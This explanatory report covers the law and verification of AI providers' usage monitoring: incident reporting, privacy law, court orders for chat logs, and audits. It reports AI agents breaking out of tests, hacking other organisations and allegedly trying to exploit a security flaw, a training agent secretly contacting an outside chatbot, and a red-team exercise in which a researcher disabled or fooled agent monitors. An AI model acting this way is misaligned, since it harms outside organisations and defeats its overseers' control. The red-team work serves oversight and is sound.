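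The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these providers to assess and reduce risks and to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay, but does not mention prompts or logs.

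Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, or by other means. The code's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, but "privacy-preserving logging" is only one of eleven example methods, alongside user feedback and bug bounties. Screening prompts and answers is also only an example. A provider could therefore comply without keeping everyone's text for 30 days.

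The provider would still need some records, because its incident report must cover the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them. The drafters warn that such evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. Providers must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
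|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
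| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors less may have to report less.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but it filed no formal report about its agents' use of RubyGems, a software registry, in May. Independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. If a customer's agents had done the same, a log kept for 30 days would have expired more than two months before the researchers made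 the incident public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A further regulation, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has governed how the Commission runs these cases since 10 August, including providers' access to the case file and the protection of confidential information.

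Companies that build on a model can also report its provider for breaking the AI Act, through a channel that the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

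The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Even if they are right, the exemption would not cover how a provider monitors paying customers.

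The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, do require logs. Companies will have to keep these automatically generated logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed most of these rules until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

### California and other states

California's SB 53 and SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

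California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but the definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A stolen API key would not normally qualify. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. So if a company promises in its framework to monitor for bioweapons work, monitoring that was voluntary becomes a legal duty.

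SB 243 concerns companion chatbots, which meet people's social needs. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. This effectively requires software to examine conversations, though it doesn't require anyone to store or read them. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they made, without identifying users, which they can do with a counter. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts chatbots that companies use only for customer service or productivity, so the letter tool should be exempt.

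### May it monitor? The GDPR and a 30-day log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not prohibit safety monitoring, but a provider must justify each part of it. Suppose the clinic is in Europe and the letter tool's provider keeps every prompt for 30 days to look for misuse.

**Who is responsible**

The clinic is the "controller" because it decides why its letters need summarising. The letter company and the model's provider are "processors", which handle the data on the clinic's instructions. But under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself how and why to use data becomes a controller for that use. The provider seems to do this when it keeps prompts in a safety log, which the clinic never asked for, to enforce its own rules. The provider could argue that its customer agreed to the log in the contract. That argument is weak if the customer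 could not refuse, but the question is unsettled.

The most plausible legal basis under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", which requires a genuine purpose, processing that is necessary for it, and a fair balance against people's rights. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security and fraud prevention as legitimate purposes. Article 55 of the AI Act is probably too general to support an argument that providers are legally obliged to keep monitoring logs.

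The patient's diagnosis makes the monitoring harder to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The clinic can use the medical care exception to have a letter summarised, but that exception seems unlikely to cover a provider checking its customers for criminal activity. The provider might find another exception in national law, but this looks like the weakest part of its case. Flagging a suspected crime raises a similar problem, since Article 10 restricts records about criminal offences.

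**Minimisation and storage limits.** A provider may keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, a full 30-day log would hold 300 million exchanges, about 3,000 of them harmful. Keeping only the 0.05% that a classifier flags would reduce the log to 150,000. The smaller log would miss some attacks that are split across several exchanges. But Microsoft's default and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) both store only selected exchanges, so a regulator could ask why a competitor needs to store all of them.

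The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping personal data. Thirty days seems defensible, since some misuse unfolds over several weeks. Keeping flagged chats for two years and their scores for seven years is harder to defend when most flags for rare dangers are wrong. The provider could make its retention policy easier to defend by deleting any flag that a reviewer has cleared.

**Notice and individual rights.** If the provider is a controller, it must tell the receptionist about the log. In principle it must tell the patient too, but if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR lets it publish the information instead. The clinic should also mention the log in its privacy notice, where patients are more likely to see it. Both the receptionist and the patient can ask for a copy of their data, which could include a risk score. They can also object to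 the processing, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A model's refusal to answer is unlikely to have such effects, but an automatic ban that stops a freelance translator from working might. The law allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand that a human reconsider it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a misuse score that a reviewer approves without reading the conversation.

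Article 22 protects individuals, so the letter company could not use it to challenge the suspension of its corporate account. The receptionist might be able to use it if OpenAI blocked her identifier and nobody could unblock it, but she would have to show that losing the tool affected her significantly.

### US law relies more on consent

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The main federal limits on monitoring come from two parts of a 1986 statute, and most providers can satisfy them through their terms of service.

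The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting messages in transit, but allows it if one party to the conversation consents. A company whose model receives and answers a message could argue that it is itself a party. The Act also has exceptions for communication service providers that need to protect their own rights or property.

California law requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation. A visitor using a chatbot on a clinic's website might reasonably think that only the clinic can read the chat. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies' customer-service lines sued Google, which supplied the AI used on those lines. A federal judge let the case proceed because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own models. Since the law provides for damages of $5,000 per violation, a developer should tell visitors before they type that an AI provider processes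 and may keep what they write.

The Stored Communications Act lets a service look at the messages it stores but restricts whom it may show them to. The service may give them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act permits this disclosure but does not require it, and the exception covers suicide as well as threats to others. Providers therefore have wide, though not unlimited, legal discretion over when to call the police.

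It is unclear how well the Stored Communications Act of 1986 fits chatbots. The law protects text that a company holds for storage or processing only if the company may not access the text for other purposes. A provider that reserves the right to read prompts or train on them may therefore weaken its customers' protection against subpoenas from third parties. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, but the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

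### The New York Times case

The best-known demand for AI conversations came from a copyright case to which the users were not parties. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted the conversations to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API traffic from customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with ZDR.

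OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep most of what it had already saved. If a user deleted a chat about her divorce in June, a dispute about newspaper articles could therefore have led OpenAI to keep the chat past its promised 30-day deletion deadline.

The publishers also asked to read 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, then tried to hand over only the conversations in it that matched search terms. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order sufficiently protected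 users' privacy.

That reasoning is understandable, since search terms might miss evidence OpenAI needs for its defense as well as evidence against it. But removing names has the same limits here as in Project Lily, and the people in the sample had no practical way to object.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

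### Search warrants

US police usually need a warrant to get the contents of stored messages, and OpenAI's policy requires one for conversations. To get a warrant, investigators have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The standard for basic account details is lower. Investigators can also tell a company to preserve its existing records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, so the company may have to keep logs it would ordinarily delete after 30 days.

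In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a person's ChatGPT data. The suspected operator of a child-abuse website had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. Investigators asked OpenAI to identify the person behind those prompts and hand over his other conversations. A provider can answer such a request only if it has kept text it can search.

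This case involved one suspect, but the same method could identify everyone who asked a particular question. If police investigating a poisoning requested the names of all users who had recently asked about a certain toxin, most would be students, novelists and worried parents. The longer a provider keeps its logs, the more of these people such a search would expose.

### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

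In many countries, the law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided in *United States v. Heppner* that this protection did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude.

Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had used the consumer version of Claude to work out a possible defence. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home. Judge Rakoff let prosecutors use them for several reasons. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect his prompts and disclose them to the authorities. US law also protects material that lawyers prepare for a case, but Heppner's lawyers had neither written these documents nor asked for them. Sending them to his lawyers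 afterwards did not make them privileged.

Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. A business contract that promises confidentiality would weaken one of his reasons. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, on the day Rakoff announced his ruling. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and the judge protected her work with ChatGPT as her own preparation for the case, describing such programs as tools rather than people. Neither ruling binds other courts.

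The prosecutors did not need Anthropic's logs, since they found the documents in Heppner's home. ZDR would not have helped him.

### A European law firm

Suppose a law firm in Brussels defends a manufacturer that a competitor is suing in New York. Prosecutors in the United States and Europe are also investigating the manufacturer for bribery. A lawyer at the firm pastes a draft witness statement into a tool built on a US provider's model and asks the tool to find weaknesses in the statement. The table shows what others might later find outside the firm's computers.

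| Arrangement | What the provider could hand over | What the firm or its cloud company could hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 30-day log | Prompt, answer and risk scores | Nothing extra |
| ZDR | Account and usage records, and any text that a feature has stored | Nothing extra |
| ZDR with PSP | Alert categories and an index of records, perhaps the text | Selected exchanges from the past 30 days |
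| OpenAI Private Retention | Encrypted text, readable if OpenAI can get a key | Possibly the key |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in the firm's cloud | Account and usage records, perhaps the text | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days |

US prosecutors could serve a warrant on the provider for the log even if it is stored in Frankfurt, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US companies to produce data under their control wherever they store it. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad, so the provider might have to break one law to obey the other. The firm could argue that the text is privileged, and its argument would be much stronger than Heppner's because a lawyer wrote the prompt as part of the defence. But the firm can argue this only if it knows about the warrant, and US courts can forbid a provider to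 tell its customer.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let a judge in one member state order a service in another to produce content for a criminal case within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation restricts orders for lawyers' privileged data. It normally directs orders to the controller, which is another reason it matters whether the provider is one. A service that processes users' data is covered only if storage is a defining part of the service, so a chat product with a saved history may be covered, but an API with zero data retention may not be.

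The competitor could more easily demand documents from the manufacturer than from the provider. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the provider cannot give the text to a private opponent without consent. If the Act doesn't apply, the competitor could try to subpoena the provider, and the firm would have to rely on privilege.

Regulators have less interest in the draft but could still receive part of it. A data protection authority can inspect the provider's logs, although national law may limit its access to information that lawyers must keep secret. The AI Office could see a prompt that formed part of a serious incident, after the provider removed anything EU law protects.

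### Logs in the customer's own cloud

The least settled question is whether a provider controls a log stored in its customer's cloud account. To decide control, some US courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document. Others, including federal courts in New York, also ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. Under PSP, OpenAI's software can find and decrypt the firm's records while it scans them. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to practical ability, and OpenAI could answer that its staff cannot read the records and that the firm can withdraw the key.

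A court might also order a provider to save text that its software would normally discard. The 2025 preservation order required this for ordinary logs but exempted customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so it did not show whether a court would require a provider to save their text too. Making a provider redesign its scanner to copy a customer's text would be a much bigger demand, and the provider would probably challenge it.

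Prosecutors can also seek a business's data from its cloud company. The US Justice Department's 2017 guidance advises them to ask the business first where practical, but they don't have to follow that advice. If the business controls the encryption key, the cloud company may be able to hand over only encrypted text.

Holding the log also gives the firm new duties. Once it expects to have to produce the records, it may have to turn off the 30-day automatic deletion, so a log meant to be temporary could last as long as the case. The firm should have the provider and the cloud company agree in advance to tell it about any demand unless the law forbids them to, which would give it time to claim privilege in court. If the firm withdraws the key to defeat an order it already knows about, it could face a charge of contempt or obstruction.

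## Checking a provider's claims about its monitoring

A court can order a provider to hand over its records, but a buyer or journalist usually has to judge the monitoring from what the provider chooses to show. Providers make five main claims about their monitoring, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence available now |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches misuse | Outsiders send known attacks through the live system and publish the share it missed | Companies' own tests, bounty programmes, selected cases, some government testing |
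| It spares legitimate use | Independent experts judge a random sample of blocked requests | Average flag rates and counts of successful appeals |
| The company deletes content on time | An auditor searches every system, including backups, for records past their deletion date | Contracts, privacy policies and general security audits |
| Staff cannot read it | An auditor with a staff member's permissions tries to read it and fails | Companies' descriptions, and access logs for some customers |
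| The data serves only safety | An auditor traces every copy and every program that reads it | Contracts and privacy policies |

Catch rates and false positive rates only make sense together, since a provider could catch all misuse by blocking every request. Claims about deletion, staff access and what the data is used for are harder to prove than these rates because they are claims that something never happens. Finding one patient's letter on a server after its deletion date would show that the provider had broken its promise to delete, but searches that find nothing can't fully confirm that it kept the promise.

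### What the companies publish

Companies describe a new model's tests in a system card. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in blocked cyber activity for GPT-5.6. That could be a rise from 1% to 10% or from 9% to 90%, and a buyer would need to know which.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer, at 186 pages according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its appendix on monitoring includes evaluations of the monitors, but it covers Anthropic's internal use of its models. For use by customers, the report concludes that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misbehaviour by the model is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", but readers can't convert that phrase into a miss rate.

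The report also includes an admission that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Darth Sahara (2026) explained in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The usual logs therefore cannot show what the classifiers would have caught.

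A classifier's test score does not reveal a gap like this, because the score describes only the traffic that the classifier sees. If misuse is equally common in screened and unscreened traffic, then:

share of misuse caught = share of traffic screened × share caught when screened

If a classifier catches 90% of misuse but 10% of traffic bypasses it, the system catches only 81%. A buyer should therefore ask what share of traffic each check covers and how the provider would notice if a check stopped running, since Anthropic took eleven months to notice when this happened to one of its own.

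OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers the period from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported its figures, along with details from related OpenAI reports. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

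SecurityWeek described a stricter rule for OpenAI's research monitoring, under which staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. If that rule already applied in September, OpenAI seems to have missed the deadline. SecurityWeek also reported OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. That figure shows serious effort but does not measure the detection rate.

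OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across customers' accounts after release. The account in 日本時事新聞 doesn't say how much misuse they find or how many honest customers they investigate. Response times cover only the incidents that a company noticed. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter that an incident in Anthropic's testing in April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

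Transparency reports, which count bans and appeals, measure activity more than accuracy. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. Anthropic's misuse reports describe notable cases. In the September edition, only one case, of illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos, the models with the strictest monitoring. This is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have deterred criminals or the monitoring may have missed them. Fable had also been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

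Counts of government requests for users' data are more useful when they separate requests for account details from requests for conversations and give the number of people affected. One warrant might cover a single suspect or everyone who asked about a certain toxin, so the number of warrants alone could make a broad search look minor.

Outside scorecards usually reward disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for describing how it gets its training data, which includes data from users who opted in. The report cites Anthropic's own system card as evidence, so the point does not confirm that Anthropic excluded data from users who had not opted in.

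### Certificates, access logs and outside tests

Salespeople often offer a security certificate as their first evidence. In a SOC 2 audit, which is common in the United States, an accounting firm examines controls that the provider has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. These reports are good evidence about things like who can get into a database, but the audits don't normally measure how many attacks a classifier misses or whether its flags are fair.

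OpenAI says an independent auditor has evaluated the infrastructure behind its API and its business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT. That list does not mention personal ChatGPT plans. A buyer should ask for the full audit report and check which products and months it covers, which controls failed, and whether the auditor tested deletion from the abuse monitoring log.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an independent audit of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) or Private Safety Processing (PSP) as of early December 2026. OpenAI wrote the white paper on PSP itself. The Greyhound Research analyst quoted by CBINEWS considered PSP's design entirely feasible but saw verification as the difficulty. Google let NCC Group examine Private AI Compute, which shows that an outside review is possible. Remote attestation could later let customers check which program is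 running.

Large banks helped to design EFS, though that is different from inspecting the finished system. According to Help Net Security, eight of them worked out what they would need to know, including "what automated review can and cannot see" and when a person may look. A smaller buyer could ask Anthropic the same questions.

Access logs let a customer continuously check one promise, about when the provider's staff view its records. The customer can test the log by opening a support case that requires staff to look at a particular record. If no entry appears, the log is incomplete, but an entry shows only that the log covers access through the normal support tools. An engineer with direct access to the storage might still leave no entry. Logs kept by the customer's own cloud account are stronger evidence because the provider cannot edit them, though they cannot show what software does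 with text after decrypting it.

Outside testers can check a provider's monitoring by trying to beat it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A document review would probably have missed both results.

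US and UK government institutes also test Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with materially improving the company's security. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to guard against blind spots. Such tests can show that a particular attack works, but they are weaker evidence that monitoring treats ordinary customers fairly, because testers would need access to real flags to check that.

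Researchers could get that access by working inside the company for a time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedded assessors can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. The bioweapon classifier gap was one such risk because the fault was in a setting, not the classifier. An earlier GovAI paper, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, reviews monitoring alongside four other kinds of safeguard.

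### Checking 300 deletions

If an auditor searches for 300 records picked at random from those the provider should have deleted and finds none, this result only puts an upper limit on the share of such records that the provider failed to delete.

If 1% of deletions failed, the chance of finding no failures among 300 records would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of deletions fail. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of records checked approximates this upper limit, so showing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks without a failure. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

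A provider can pass this check even when many deletions fail. If it tries to delete 10 million exchanges a day and fails on 0.2% of them, it leaves 20,000 behind every day but would still pass about 55% of the time.

Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose deletion works everywhere except in the batch service, which holds 0.5% of the records, and fails there every time. A sample of 300 records would include no batch records about 22% of the time. The auditor would then report a clean result, even though every letter a clinic sent for overnight processing was still on the server. Sampling 300 records from each service separately would expose the fault.

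The calculation assumes that the search always finds a surviving copy. If it finds only 80% of them, perhaps because it skips some backups, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it skips all backups, the result does not apply to them. An auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list. If the provider supplies a list of records that its deletion software has processed, the sample cannot include any record that the software overlooked. Exchanges like Anthropic's unlogged contractor chats might not be on any list. Even a perfect check would not cover risk scores or summaries made from the text, or show that staff had not read a letter before it was deleted.

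Random sampling is a poor way to find missed misuse. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier missed ten harmful ones, so an auditor would have to read about a million unflagged exchanges to find one. This would invade the privacy of a huge number of users and provide very little information. Sending invented attacks through the system is better. If the system caught 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. Attacks the auditor did not think of could evade the system much more often.

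### What should stay secret

Providers have good reason to hide some details. If a company announced that it investigates an account after five flags in a week, a careful attacker would stop at four. Publishing a list of the techniques a classifier misses would help attackers even more.

But secrecy also makes bans harder to appeal, and it hurts honest users more than attackers. An attacker with 5,000 fraudulent accounts can send slight variations of a request to see which ones the model refuses, and abandon the accounts that get banned, whereas a virologist with one account would risk losing it by trying the same thing.

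A company can explain an individual decision without publishing its detection methods. It could tell a banned user which exchange broke which rule, and withhold the score and the signals that linked the account to others. A criminal would learn that one exchange had been flagged, which the ban already suggested. The company could delay the explanation if it might endanger a victim or an active investigation.

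Attackers would also gain little from knowing average false positive rates, including separate rates for doctors and security professionals, appeal outcomes, or the share of traffic that each check covers. Details of a current weakness could help them, but a company can publish those once it has fixed the fault. Anthropic found its classifier gap in April and disclosed it in August.

### Auditors, regulators and the public

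An auditor can see the most, because a provider can share thresholds, code and unredacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials, so METR could comment on what the public version left out. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared a private supplement that included some results of internal monitoring.

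The terms are sometimes worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company would have allowed a damning one. METR expects different terms in future. Anyone relying on an audit should find out who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw and who could have stopped publication.

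A regulator such as the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, whereas a congressman who writes a letter depends largely on the company's willingness to answer. Regulators have to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn that an investigation has ended but not how well the monitoring worked. Giving regulators users' conversations would create another privacy problem, but they could answer most questions with planted test cases and aggregate figures instead.

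Auditors and regulators do not yet have an agreed standard for good monitoring. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) explains that the UK institute wants to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements. Until such standards exist, an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company monitors its models as it claims to, not that the monitoring is adequate.

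The public gets the least detail, and often gets it late. The August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considered this a long delay at the current pace of AI. Important facts can also go unnoticed in a long document. The Next Web observed that most coverage led with Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk, but it considered the classifier gap more serious.

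A clinic choosing between two providers can compare only their public figures. Anthropic reports how much less often Fable now switches models than before, and OpenAI reports how much more its safeguards block than its earlier ones. The clinic cannot tell from these figures which company would interrupt its doctors more often.
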